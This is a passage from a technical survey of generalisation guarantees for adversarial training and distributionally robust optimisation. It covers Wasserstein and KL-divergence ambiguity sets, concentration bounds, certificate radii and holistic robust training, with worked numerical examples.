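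This can happen on any example, so the sample size does not limit it. For convex losses with such kinks, *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) cites a bound of order

$$L\alpha\sqrt T+\frac{L\alpha T}{n}.$$

For example, training for 200 epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 128 takes about 78,200 updates. With $L=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the first term is 2.8 and the second is 0.016, ignoring constants. More data would reduce only the second. The 2022 paper also derives bounds for adversarial training that depend on the size of the kinks. This size is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so adversarial training with a very small budget behaves almost like ordinary training.

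Kinks might explain why adversarial training overfits more as it continues, but these bounds don't explain the most distinctive feature of robust overfitting, which is that it usually begins just after a cut in the learning rate. The bounds grow in proportion to the step size, so they should grow more slowly after a cut. This isn't a contradiction, because the gap can rise fast while staying below an upper bound that rises slowly. Uniform stability also considers every possible pair of samples, so it gives the same value for photographs as for random noise.

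*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* looks for a better training algorithm rather than a better bound. If the ordinary loss is smooth, the adversarial loss can have kinks but is still weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of $\|\theta\|^2$ makes it convex. The paper uses this property to design stable training methods.

### From sample to population by transport

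Transport bounds start from the distance between the two distributions. Suppose the loss changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between two examples. Take the cheapest plan for turning $P_n$ into $P$. Each piece of mass changes its loss by at most $K$ times the distance it travels, so

$$L(\theta;P)-L(\theta;P_n)\le K\,W(P_n,P).$$

The same holds for adversarial loss. If we shift an input by some distance, its whole neighbourhood shifts with it, so the worst loss in the neighbourhood changes by at most $K$ times that distance. In this bound the adversary costs nothing extra. (The plan must be able to change an example's label at a finite price, since the class proportions in a sample rarely match those in $P$ exactly.)

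The trouble is how slowly $W(P_n,P)$ shrinks. To have a training example within distance $t$ of every point in a $d$-dimensional cube takes on the order of $t^{-d}$ examples, so with $n$ examples the typical distance is about $n^{-1/d}$. Leaving out constants:

| Dimension $d$ | $n^{-1/d}$ at $n=50{,}000$ | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1,024 times |
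| 26 | 0.66 | 67 million times |
| 3,072 | 0.996 | about $10^{925}$ times |

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates. The relevant dimension can be much lower if realistic images fill only a thin part of that space, but even at 26 dimensions, more data barely helps. The factor $K$ makes things worse because it is usually estimated for a network as the product of its layers' spectral norms, which was 43 million in the 16-layer example.

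The rate is slow because the transport bound is a uniform bound over a very large collection of functions. $W(P_n,P)$ equals the largest gap between population and sample averages over all functions with $K=1$, a far richer collection than any one network design can represent.

### Concave certificates

A single constant $K$ also overstates the harm when the loss levels off. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces it with a curve. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest rise in loss that anyone can cause by moving one training example a distance of at most $t$. Draw the lowest concave curve $C(t)$ that lies on or above $\Delta(t)$. For every distribution $Q$ within Wasserstein distance $t$ of $P_n$,

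$$L(\theta;Q)\le L(\theta;P_n)+C(t).$$

In the proof, each piece of mass that moves a distance $s$ raises the loss by at most $C(s)$. Since $C$ is concave, the average of $C(s)$ is at most $C$ of the average distance, and that distance is at most $t$. The loss needn't be convex, differentiable or even Lipschitz.

Suppose a regression model's predictions change by at most one unit per unit of distance, and its loss is half the squared error, capped at 0.5. The Lipschitz bound on the rise is $t$, and the concave bound is $t-t^2/2$ for $t$ up to 1. At $t=0.66$, the factor for 26 dimensions, these are 0.66 and 0.44. Since the loss never exceeds 0.5, the Lipschitz bound is vacuous and the concave bound is barely informative.

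Chu bounds the generalisation gap by assuming that $P$ lies within distance $t$ of $P_n$ and taking the largest $C(t)$ over all models. Chu illustrates the advantage of this bound with a network of GPT-3's size, an input dimension of 12,288 and a billion examples. One existing complexity bound for adversarial loss has a factor of 8.13 in this case, while $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.998. But $n^{-1/d}$ is 1 with a single example, so a billion examples reduce Chu's bound by 0.2%. That bound limits how much harm a shift in the data can do, but gives almost no information about learning from a sample.

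Chu also shows that an adversary adds at most $\varepsilon$ times the product of the layer norms to a network's Rademacher complexity. This bound has no separate dependence on width or depth. It also lacks the $1/\sqrt n$ factor in Yin and colleagues' linear result, so it doesn't shrink with more data when the attacker's budget is fixed.

In Chu's experiments on 1,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network's accuracy gap did not grow sharply with width or depth, and it was larger for 196-pixel images than for 3,136-pixel images. Yin and colleagues had instead found a larger gap in higher dimensions, using linear classifiers. The two studies used different models, and changing the resolution also changes how much detail an image contains, so neither study alone settles how dimension affects the gap.

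### Escaping the slow rate

A DRO loss can exceed the population loss even if its ambiguity set does not contain $P$, so much smaller balls can be useful. If we measure distance by the root mean square movement (the 2-Wasserstein distance) and the radius $\rho$ is small, the worst distribution in the ball raises the loss by about $\rho G$, where $G$ is the root mean square gradient of the loss over the sample. For one fixed model, the training average differs from the population average by about $s/\sqrt n$ by chance, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the loss. If $s$ is always at most a constant times $G$, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough to cover this difference in any dimension.

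In 2023 Gao proved a guarantee of this kind for whole classes of losses, with a small remainder term. The guarantee requires an assumption about $P$ that links how much a loss varies to how steep it is. In the same year, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick removed the remainder for bounded inputs and smooth losses. In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) describe their conditions on the loss as more restrictive when the radius does not shrink with $n$.

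The assumption about $P$ can fail when the data form separate clusters. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, one unit apart, with loss 0 at one and 1 at the other. With 10,000 examples, the average loss has a standard deviation of 0.005. A 2-Wasserstein ball of radius $1/\sqrt n=0.01$ lets only $0.01^2=0.0001$ of the mass move from one input to the other, so the DRO loss is 0.0001 above the training loss and is often below the population loss. An ordinary Wasserstein ball of the same radius lets 1% of the mass move, which raises the loss by two standard deviations. Photographs of different kinds of object may well form such clusters.

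### A radius for the sample and a radius for the attacker

The radii in these results tend to zero as $n$ grows, because they allow for statistical error, which disappears in the limit. An attacker's budget does not shrink with $n$, since someone who can change every pixel by 8/255 can still do so after the developers have collected more data. Birrell and Shen sort earlier guarantees by whether the radius shrinks or stays fixed, and treat a fixed radius as the right setting for adversarial training.

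With a fixed radius, the aim is to estimate the worst-case loss around $P$ from the worst-case loss around $P_n$. This turns out to be an ordinary averaging problem. Let $c(z,z')$ be the cost of moving an example from $z$ to $z'$. Under mild conditions,

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}L(\theta;Q)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\lambda(\theta;z)]\big\},\qquad \ell_\lambda(\theta;z)=\sup_{z'}\{\ell(\theta;z')-\lambda c(z,z')\},$$

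where $W_c$ is the least average cost of turning one distribution into the other. The right-hand side contains an average over $P$ of a modified loss, and we can estimate it by an average over the sample. The error is then of order $1/\sqrt n$ for a class of limited complexity, instead of $n^{-1/d}$.

Sinha and colleagues built a certificate on this identity, with squared Euclidean distance as the cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\theta$ and every $\rho$ satisfy

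$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}L(\theta;Q)\le\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\lambda(\theta;z_i)+s_n,$$

where $s_n$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and depends on the covering number of the class of losses. An attacker who moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$ has an average squared movement of at most $\varepsilon^2$, so setting $\rho=\varepsilon^2$ gives a certificate for test adversarial loss.

The method works because, if the loss is smooth in its input and $\lambda$ is large enough, subtracting $\lambda$ times the squared distance makes the attacker's objective concave. Gradient ascent then finds its true maximum, which PGD cannot guarantee. However, a large $\lambda$ makes the bound loose at larger budgets. For a loss that rises with slope 1 and a budget of 0.1, the true rise is 0.1, while the certificate gives $0.01\lambda+1/(4\lambda)$. That equals 0.1 at $\lambda=5$, 0.125 at $\lambda=10$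 and 0.505 at $\lambda=50$. A sharply curved loss requires a large $\lambda$, and ReLU networks are not smooth, so the guarantee requires other activations.

### Concentration for the usual attack budget

The usual budget corresponds to a cost that is zero within distance $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it. Birrell and Shen proved guarantees that cover this cost as well as softer versions, in which the attacker may exceed the budget at a price. Let $V$ be the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the class achieves around $P$, and $V_n$ the same quantity around $P_n$. If losses lie between 0 and $b$, then for every $t>0$

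$$\Pr\big[V-V_n\ge2D_n+t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2/b^2},$$

and the same holds for $V_n-V$. Here $D_n$ measures the complexity of the class through its covering numbers. With $b=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $t=0.01$, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so chance variation between samples is a minor concern and nearly everything depends on $D_n$.

They also proved that, with high probability, the trained model's worst-case loss around $P$ exceeds the best possible by at most $4D_n+t$ plus the optimisation error. This error is how far training ended above the minimum on the sample, and PGD training has no proven limit on it.

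For the hard budget, the adversary does not increase the covering numbers. If two models have losses within some distance of each other at every input, their worst-case losses are at least as close, by the same argument that Xiao and colleagues used for margins. With $k$ parameters in a ball of radius 1 and a loss that changes by at most $K_\theta$ per unit of change in the parameters,

$$D_n\le24\sqrt{\frac{2K_\theta bk}{n}}.$$

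With $K_\theta=b=1$, the term $2D_n$ drops below 0.1 only when there are about 460,000 examples for every parameter. The input dimension can still affect this term through $K_\theta$.

Birrell and Shen improve on earlier work in how their bound depends on the radius. One earlier result for $p$-Wasserstein balls has an error term with a factor of $\rho^{-(p-1)}$, which is 32 for $p=2$ and a radius of 8/255 and grows without limit as the radius shrinks. Other earlier results have error terms that do not tend to zero as $n$ grows if the radius stays fixed. Birrell and Shen's bound avoids both problems. A soft budget adds little to the bound, since for some penalties it has about the same effect on the covering numbers as one more parameter. For classification, they extend the guarantees to an attacker who reweights the examples as well as moving them, with KL divergence as a special case.

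### A central limit theorem for adversarial training

Concentration inequalities limit how far an estimate can stray, while a central limit theorem gives the shape and width of its fluctuations. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proved two central limit theorems for the lowest adversarial loss that any classifier can achieve on the sample. They studied an idealised version of the problem that allows every possible classifier, including ones that assign probabilities to the classes, and uses one minus the probability of the correct class as the loss.

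One theorem shows that the difference between this minimum and its expected value, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approaches a normal distribution. The other theorem covers the difference from the population value, but only after smoothing, which changes the quantity under study. Both theorems require the solution of a related transport problem to be unique. Kim and Kwon proved uniqueness for two classes when each has a density and a connected support. They also showed that the best classifiers and attacks on the sample converge to those of the population, and derived bounds on the generalisation error.

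Measuring the training minimum from its expected value leaves out what matters most for the gap, which is that training loss is systematically lower than population loss. Suppose inputs are uniform in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and the labels are coin tosses, so no classifier can have a population loss below 1/2. Let the adversary move each coordinate by up to 0.1, and draw 100 examples. In more than nine samples in ten, no two examples with different labels lie within 0.2 of each other in every coordinate, so some classifier has zero adversarial loss on the sample. The training minimum therefore hardly fluctuates, but the gap is almost always 1/2 or more.

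## How does a KL-divergence ball account for finite data?

A Wasserstein ball prepares for test examples that lie a short distance from the training examples. Finite sampling also distorts proportions: some kinds of example turn up too often in the sample, some too seldom and some not at all. A KL ball allows for this by changing the weights. For a model $\theta$, it replaces the training loss with

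$$C_r(\theta)=\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(P_n,Q)\le r}L(\theta;Q).$$

$\mathrm{KL}(P_n,Q)$ measures how surprising the sample would be if $Q$ were the population, so the ball contains the populations that could plausibly have produced the sample. The method needs only one loss $\ell_i$ for each training example, which can be ordinary or adversarial.

### From Sanov's theorem to a failure probability

Suppose first that an example can take only $k$ different values, or outcomes. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, derive the failure probability from Sanov's theorem, which limits how often a sample looks very different from its population. The argument is mostly counting:

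1. Suppose outcome $i$ makes up a share $\hat p_i$ of the sample and has probability $p_i$ under $P$. Any one sequence of draws with these shares has probability $\prod_i p_i^{n\hat p_i}$.
2. At most $e^{nH}$ sequences have the same shares, where $H=-\sum_i\hat p_i\log\hat p_i$. If the shares $\hat p$ were themselves the population, each such sequence would have probability $e^{-nH}$, and these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.
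3. Multiplying the two, the probability of drawing a sample with shares $\hat p$ is at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p,P)}$.
4. Each share takes one of $n+1$ values, so there are at most $(n+1)^k$ possible sets of shares. Adding up those whose divergence exceeds $r$ gives

$$\Pr[\mathrm{KL}(P_n,P)>r]\le(n+1)^k e^{-rn}.$$

For all other samples, $P$ lies in the ball, so $C_r(\theta)$ is at least the population loss for every $\theta$, including the one that training returns.

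The factor $(n+1)^k$ weakens the bound only slightly when $k$ is small. With two outcomes and 10,000 examples, $r=0.0021$ is enough for 95% confidence. But colour images of CIFAR-10's size, with ten possible labels, have about $10^{7399}$ possible outcomes, and no conceivable sample is large enough to make the bound informative.

### How the worst case reweights the examples

A maximum over distributions looks hard to compute, but it reduces to a small calculation. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solves the problem for the observed examples by minimising over two numbers. Calculus removes one of them. If $B$ is the largest loss that any outcome can have, seen or unseen, the result is

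$$C_r(\theta)=\min_{\tau\ge B}\Big\{\tau-e^{-r}\prod_{i=1}^n(\tau-\ell_i)^{1/n}\Big\}.$$

At the best $\tau$, example $i$ has weight proportional to $1/(\tau-\ell_i)$, so examples with higher losses count for more. If these weights sum to less than 1, the remaining weight goes to an outcome with loss $B$.

Suppose three training examples have losses 1, 2 and 6, and $r=0.1$. If no outcome has a loss above 6, the worst-case weights are 0.208, 0.238 and 0.554, which raise the average loss from 3 to 4.01. If an unseen outcome could have a loss of 20, the worst-case distribution puts 8.7% of its mass on that outcome, and the average becomes 4.75. A distribution in the ball can put at most $1-e^{-r}$ of its mass outside the sample, which is 9.5% at $r=0.1$. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so even this small share can make $C_r$ infinite. To use the ball with cross-entropy, one has to cap the loss or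 keep all the mass on the training examples.

For small $r$ there is a simpler formula. Near $P_n$, the KL divergence is about half of a weighted sum of squared changes in probability. Maximising the average loss under a limit on that sum gives

$$C_r(\theta)\approx L(\theta;P_n)+\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_n(\ell)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_n$ is the variance over the training sample. The corresponding weights are

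$$\frac1n\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2r}{\mathrm{Var}_n(\ell)}}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\right),$$

with $\bar\ell$ the average training loss. In the example with three losses the approximation gives 3.97, close to the exact 4.01. Van Parys and colleagues prove the approximation for samples that contain every possible outcome. They interpret the second term as the price of protection against disappointing test results. This price is lower for samples on which the losses vary less.

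When a network trains on $C_r$, each update therefore gives more weight to the examples with the highest current loss. This may not help adversarial training, since Lee and colleagues raised robust test accuracy by removing the hardest images. The reweighting also fades as the network memorises its sample, because once all the training losses are close to zero, their variance is too, and the weights are nearly equal again.

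### Why the order of the arguments matters

In the other ball, $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_n)\le r$, the worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ set so that the divergence equals $r$. For losses 1, 2 and 6 and $r=0.1$, the weights are 0.203, 0.248 and 0.549, and the worst-case average is 3.99. The two balls hardly differ on the observed examples.

The two balls differ in how they treat inputs missing from the sample, because the reversed ball only reweights the training examples and its worst-case loss never exceeds the largest observed loss. Suppose a classifier fails on one input in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 contains no such input 37% of the time, and the reversed ball then gives an error of zero at every radius. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that for any certificate that never exceeds the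 largest observed loss, and any rate $r>0$, there is a population on which the certificate's failure probability falls more slowly than $e^{-rn}$. This includes the ball $\mathrm{KL}(P_n,Q)\le r$ if $Q$ is confined to the training examples. Even so, Van Parys and colleagues note that the reversed ball was the usual choice in earlier work.

### Error rates

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, only the total mass on mistakes matters. Let $\hat p$ be the observed error rate. The worst case over the ball is the largest $q$ that satisfies

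$$\hat p\log\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\le r.$$

For a model fixed in advance, Chernoff's bound for repeated coin tosses removes the factor $(n+1)^k$. The true error rate exceeds $q$ with probability at most $e^{-rn}$, so $r=\ln(20)/n$ is enough for 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, this radius is 0.0003. The table compares it with two larger ones.

| Observed error | Bound at $r=0.0003$ (95%, one fixed model) | Bound at $r=0.0021$ (95% by Sanov's theorem, $k=2$) | Bound at $r=0.1$ |
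|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 5.55% | 6.6% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 51.2% | 53.3% | 71.3% |

At an observed error of 50%, the smallest radius adds 1.2 points, the same as Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's margin is the same at every error rate, but the KL margin shrinks to 0.55 points at 5% and 0.03 points at zero. With no observed mistakes, the condition reduces to $q\le1-e^{-r}$, and we can check the guarantee directly. A model with true error $p>1-e^{-r}$ makes no mistakes on $n$ examples with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is less than $e^{-rn}$.

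A radius of 0.1 is very large by this standard. With 10,000 examples, it reduces the failure probability for one fixed model to $e^{-1000}$. Only the freedom to choose among many models could justify a radius this large. Covering $M$ candidate models at once, as with Hoeffding's margin, requires $r=\ln(M/\delta)/n$. For a network the size of a ResNet-18 and 50,000 images, this radius is about 4,900, so the bound is again vacuous.

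### When the data are continuous

Since $\mathrm{KL}(P_n,P)$ is infinite for a continuous population, the ball excludes $P$ at every radius, and the proof from Sanov's theorem no longer applies.

Van Parys and colleagues set the radius equal to the rate at which the failure probability should fall, rather than choosing it so that the ball contains $P$ with a given probability. This can avoid the obstacle because the loss bound can be right even when the ball excludes $P$. For example, if we only want the error rate of one fixed model, each image has just two possible outcomes, right or wrong, so the calculation above holds however many pixels the images have.

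A similar argument works for any loss with a known maximum $B$. Choose $\tau$ before seeing the data. The expression $\tau-e^{-r}\prod_i(\tau-\ell_i)^{1/n}$ falls below the true loss only if

$$\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{\tau-\ell_i}{\tau-L(\theta;P)}>e^{rn}.$$

The factors are independent and each has an expected value of 1, so their product also has an expected value of 1. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds $e^{rn}$ with probability at most $e^{-rn}$. Choosing the best $\tau$ after seeing the data weakens this bound slightly. The argument does not depend on whether the ball contains $P$.

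But it requires a model chosen independently of the data, which a trained model is not. Liu and colleagues constructed a case with one parameter between 0 and 1, data spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a continuous loss. For every radius below $\log2\approx0.69$, the model with the lowest $C_r$ has a true loss above its certificate with probability 1, at every sample size. To interpret $\log 2$, suppose a model's training losses are all near zero while its true loss is half the maximum. Then $C_r$ is about $1-e^{-r}$ of the maximum, which is less than half whenever $r<\log2$.

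Something close to this happens in robust overfitting. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, the final CIFAR-10 network had a robust test error of 51.4%. If it had classified every training image correctly under attack, the KL bound would hold for it only with a radius of at least $-\log(1-0.514)=0.72$. That is about 12,000 times the radius $\ln(20)/n$ that a single fixed model needs with 50,000 images.

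### Smoothing the divergence

Liu and colleagues restored a guarantee for every model at once by letting the sample move a little before measuring the divergence. They replace $\mathrm{KL}(P_n,Q)$ with

$$\inf\{\mathrm{KL}(P',Q):\ D(P_n,P')\le s\},$$

where $D$ is either the Wasserstein or the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. The latter is at most $s$ if one can turn one distribution into the other by moving all but a share $s$ of the mass by at most $s$. A continuous population can now lie in the ball, because a small movement can spread the training points over the space between them.

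For the Lévy–Prokhorov version, the probability that the certificate fails for any model is at most

$$\Big(\frac8s\Big)^{N}e^{-rn},$$

where $N$ is the number of balls of radius $s/2$ needed to cover the space of possible examples. Each small region of that space now plays the part of one outcome. The result puts no limit on the complexity of the models, which most bounds for trained models require.

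The guarantee depends instead on the complexity of the data. Suppose the examples lie in an interval of length 1 and $s=0.1$. Ten balls cover the interval, and with 10,000 examples a KL radius of 0.0047 gives 95% confidence. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least $10^{10}$ balls, so even a KL radius of 0.1 requires more than $4\times10^{11}$ examples. For CIFAR-10 images the guarantee is vacuous. Reducing $s$ makes the ball smaller but $N$ larger. Liu and colleagues also expect the certificate to become highly sensitive to $s$ when the class of models is very complex.

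### In what sense the KL ball is optimal

There are other ways to build a certificate, such as adding a fixed margin or using another divergence. Van Parys and colleagues considered every rule that meets two conditions. The certificate must be a continuous function of the empirical distribution, and its failure probability must fall at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$, to first order in the exponent, whatever the population. They proved that, for finitely many outcomes, no rule in this class gives a lower certificate than $C_r$ for any model on any sample.

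To prove this, suppose another rule gives a value below $C_r$ when the sample has shares $\hat p$. Then some population $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p,Q) < r$ has a true loss above that value. If $Q$ is the real population, samples close to $\hat p$ occur with probability of about $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p,Q)}$, which is much larger than $e^{-rn}$ when $n$ is large. Because the other rule is continuous, it also underestimates the loss on those nearby samples, so it fails more often than the allowed rate of $e^{-rn}$.

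Liu and colleagues extended the theorem to guarantees that hold for all models at once. They also proved that, when there are finitely many outcomes, any closed and convex ambiguity set with the required failure rate must contain the whole KL ball. For continuous data, the smoothed certificates approach the smallest possible value as $s$ tends to zero. Where plain KL fails, as in their one-parameter example, no smallest certificate exists.

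This optimality holds for a fixed $r$ as $n$ grows. At $r=0.1$ and $n=50{,}000$, the failure probability is around $e^{-5000}$, far below the 5% most users would accept. To keep it at 5%, the radius has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$, and factors that become negligible in the exponent as $n$ grows with $r$ fixed start to matter. With 10,000 examples and two outcomes, for instance, the general form of Sanov's theorem gives a radius seven times as large as Chernoff's bound does, although the optimality theorem doesn't distinguish between the two.

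### Choosing the radius for 95% confidence

For a known list of $k$ outcomes, the classical recipe makes the ball large enough to contain $P$ with 95% probability. The radius is then $\chi^2_{k-1}/(2n)$, where $\chi^2_{k-1}$ is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Lam showed that this is too cautious for estimating the loss of one fixed decision. The ball has to allow for error in one number, the expected loss, not in all $k$ probabilities, so one degree of freedom is enough:

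$$r=\frac{\chi^2_1}{2n}\approx\frac{1.92}{n}.$$

With this radius, the highest and lowest average losses over the ball are close to the ends of the usual 95% confidence interval. The 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom is $1.96^2$, so $\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_n(\ell)}$ is 1.96 standard errors of the average loss. With 10,000 examples and 50% observed error, the upper end is 51.0%.

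Lam tested both radii on a stock-ordering problem with 30 observations of demand, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. With five possible levels of demand, the interval from the larger radius contained the true expected loss 99.6% of the time, and with ten or more levels it always did. The interval from the smaller radius contained it 94.1% of the time with five levels, 94.4% with ten and 95.4% with fifteen, which is about as accurate as the standard interval. With twenty levels, the larger radius makes the margin about 2.8 times as wide as it needs to be.

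Every distribution in Lam's ball puts all its mass on the observed data, but the ball still gives the right coverage in large samples because its worst-case loss follows the central limit theorem. If the sample contains no errors, however, the worst-case loss is zero. A guarantee that covers all decisions at once needs a larger radius, with a numerator above 1.92. Lam sets this radius from the largest value of a chi-squared variable that changes with the decision, and the calculation depends on how the losses of different decisions vary together.

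### Does training on the worst case give a better model?

The KL ball gives a bound on the loss, and one could also train a classifier to minimize that bound. This makes almost no difference for error rates, because the worst-case error never falls as the observed error rises. A classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, and all classifiers with no training mistakes share the bound $1-e^{-r}$. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, trace this observation for reversed balls to work from 2018. Any benefit from training on the worst case must come from a loss such as cross-entropy, which distinguishes between classifiers that make equally many mistakes.

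Even for such losses, Lam (2021) proved in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that DRO cannot beat plain training in large samples, as measured by excess loss, which is the true loss of the chosen model minus the lowest true loss any model can reach. For every penalty that grows with the excess loss at a constant or increasing rate, the expected penalty is, to first order, at least as large for DRO as for plain training. This covers both the average excess loss and its mean square.

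DRO can do worse than plain training, for example when estimating an average waiting time. Suppose the waits follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the loss is half the squared error. Plain training returns the sample average, with an expected excess loss of $0.5/n$. DRO's worst-case weights are larger on examples with high losses, which are mostly the long waits, so its estimate is too high by about $\sqrt r$. At $r=1.92/n$ this raises the expected excess loss to about $1.46/n$, nearly three times as much. A radius that shrinks faster than $1/n$ makes no difference in the limit, while one that shrinks more slowly increases the excess loss further.

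The theorem has four main conditions:

- The chosen parameters respond smoothly to changes in the data and the radius.
- The number of parameters stays fixed while the sample grows.
- The radius tends to zero.
- The shift that DRO causes has a first-order effect on the loss.

The last condition fails, for example, if we replace the waiting times with data that are symmetric around their mean. The worst-case weights then have equal effects in both directions, and the theorem does not establish which method is better.

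Lam points out that the goal in much of the literature is an upper bound on the true loss rather than a lower true loss, and does not conclude that DRO is useless. This is a good defence of the certificate but a weaker defence of the training method, because if the bound holds for every $\theta$, one can train in the ordinary way and compute $C_r(\hat\theta)$ afterwards. Training with DRO would give a lower certificate by construction, but not necessarily a better model.

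Adversarial training of a large network also falls well outside these conditions. A ResNet-18 has far more parameters than CIFAR-10 has training images, and many parameter settings can fit the training set almost perfectly. Lam's result applies when data are plentiful for the size of the model, so it neither rules out a benefit for networks nor gives a reason to expect one.

When the choice is between separate models, the smoothness condition fails and either method can do better. Suppose model A always has a loss of 0.5, while model B has a loss of 0 or 1 with an average of 0.52. With 100 examples, plain training wrongly picks B about a third of the time. DRO with $r=1.92/n$ does so only about 1% of the time, because it penalises B's variance. But if B's average is 0.48, DRO wrongly picks A more than 90% of the time, against about a third for plain training. A variance penalty helps when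 the best model's loss also varies little, and Liu and colleagues cite work by Duchi and Namkoong that also finds DRO has an advantage in that case.

### How many examples does a fixed radius require?

Two papers from 2026 study a radius that does not shrink as the sample grows. The goal is to limit the worst loss over a ball around $P$ itself, which matters if the population may shift after training. Both papers use the reversed KL direction, with $P$ in place of $P_n$, so their results do not bound ordinary test loss.

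Aigner-Horev and colleagues replace KL with the Cressie–Read divergences, a family with an order $a>1$. Order 2 is half the chi-squared divergence, and the family approaches $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ as $a$ tends to 1. For a class of VC dimension $v$ that contains a perfect classifier, the number of examples needed to bring the worst-case error down to $\eta$ is of order

$$v\left(\frac1\eta+\frac{r^{1/(a-1)}}{\eta^{a/(a-1)}}\right),$$

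leaving out the term for the confidence level. For $a=2$, $r=0.1$ and $\eta=1\%$, the bracket is 1,100, compared with 100 when there is no shift. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the number grows as $1/\eta^2$ for orders of 2 and above, as in ordinary learning, and as $1/\eta^{a/(a-1)}$ for lower orders. Ordinary training achieves both rates apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier upper bound for order 2 grew as $1/\eta^4$.

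Shifts are costly because they make rare errors much more common. For order 2, a classifier with error $p$ has a worst-case error of $p+\sqrt{2rp(1-p)}$ until this reaches 1. KL allows an even larger increase. At $r=0.1$ the two compare as follows:

| Error under $P$ | Worst case, order 2 | Worst case, $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\le r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.46% | 2.3% |
| 0.0001% | 0.045% | 1.2% |

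Under KL, reducing the ordinary error a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 0.0001%, only about halves the worst case. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the KL case open and suggest that the number of examples needed may grow faster than any power of $1/\eta$. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with $\phi$-divergences* (2026) shows that in the related problem of estimating the worst-case average of a bounded loss, the number of examples needed under KL grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A lower bound shows that this growth is unavoidable.

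## How can one training loss cover both perturbations and finite data?

Adversarial training allows for small changes to individual inputs, and a KL ball allows for a sample with the wrong proportions. A deployed model faces both problems at once, because the attacker perturbs test examples that are themselves a fresh draw from $P$. One can combine the two protections by building the ambiguity set in stages. Move the training examples within the perturbation budget to get a new distribution $P'$, then admit every $Q$ whose KL divergence from $P'$ is at most $r$:

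$$\mathcal U=\{Q:\ W_\infty(P_n,P')\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{KL}(P',Q)\le r\ \text{ for some }P'\}.$$

The largest expected loss over this set is $C_r$, the worst-case loss over a KL ball, computed with each example's adversarial loss instead of its ordinary loss. At $r=0$, it equals the training adversarial loss.

Moving the examples also lets the set contain a continuous $P$, as in the smoothed KL ball. Holistic robust (HR) training and statistically robust Wasserstein DRO (SR-WDRO) both use this idea, with different limits on the movement.

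### The HR loss

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, introduced the HR ambiguity set for decision problems such as choosing a share portfolio. Bennouna and colleagues then adapted it to neural networks. To limit the movement they use

$$\mathrm{LP}_\varepsilon(A,B)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \Pr_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[z'\text{ is further than }\varepsilon\text{ from }z\big],$$

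where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for turning $A$ into $B$. This is the smallest share of the mass that has to travel further than $\varepsilon$. For example, let $A$ have half its mass at 0 and half at 1. If $B$ has half at 0 and half at 1.2, then $\mathrm{LP}_{0.1}(A,B)=0.5$ and $\mathrm{LP}_{0.2}(A,B)=0$. If $B$ has 0.45 at 0, 0.45 at 1 and 0.10 at 2, then $\mathrm{LP}_{0.1}(A,B)=0.1$, and it would still be 0.1 if the last tenth were at 2,000.

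The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which Liu, Van Parys and Lam used for smoothing, is the smallest $s$ for which $\mathrm{LP}_s(A,B)\le s$. HR training replaces that single number with two separate limits. The budget $\varepsilon$ covers the attacker at test time, and a parameter $\alpha$ covers poisoning, in which someone has replaced or mislabelled a share of the training examples. The HR loss is

$$L^{\mathrm{HR}}_{\varepsilon,\alpha,r}(\theta)=\max\big\{L(\theta;Q):\ \mathrm{LP}_\varepsilon(P_n,P')\le\alpha,\ \mathrm{KL}(P',Q)\le r\ \text{for some }P'\big\}.$$

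With $\alpha=0$ this is the maximum over $\mathcal U$.

Although the maximum ranges over continuous distributions too, Bennouna and Van Parys reduced it to a finite problem. Let $\ell_i$ be the adversarial loss on training example $i$, and $B$ the largest loss that any possible example can have. Then

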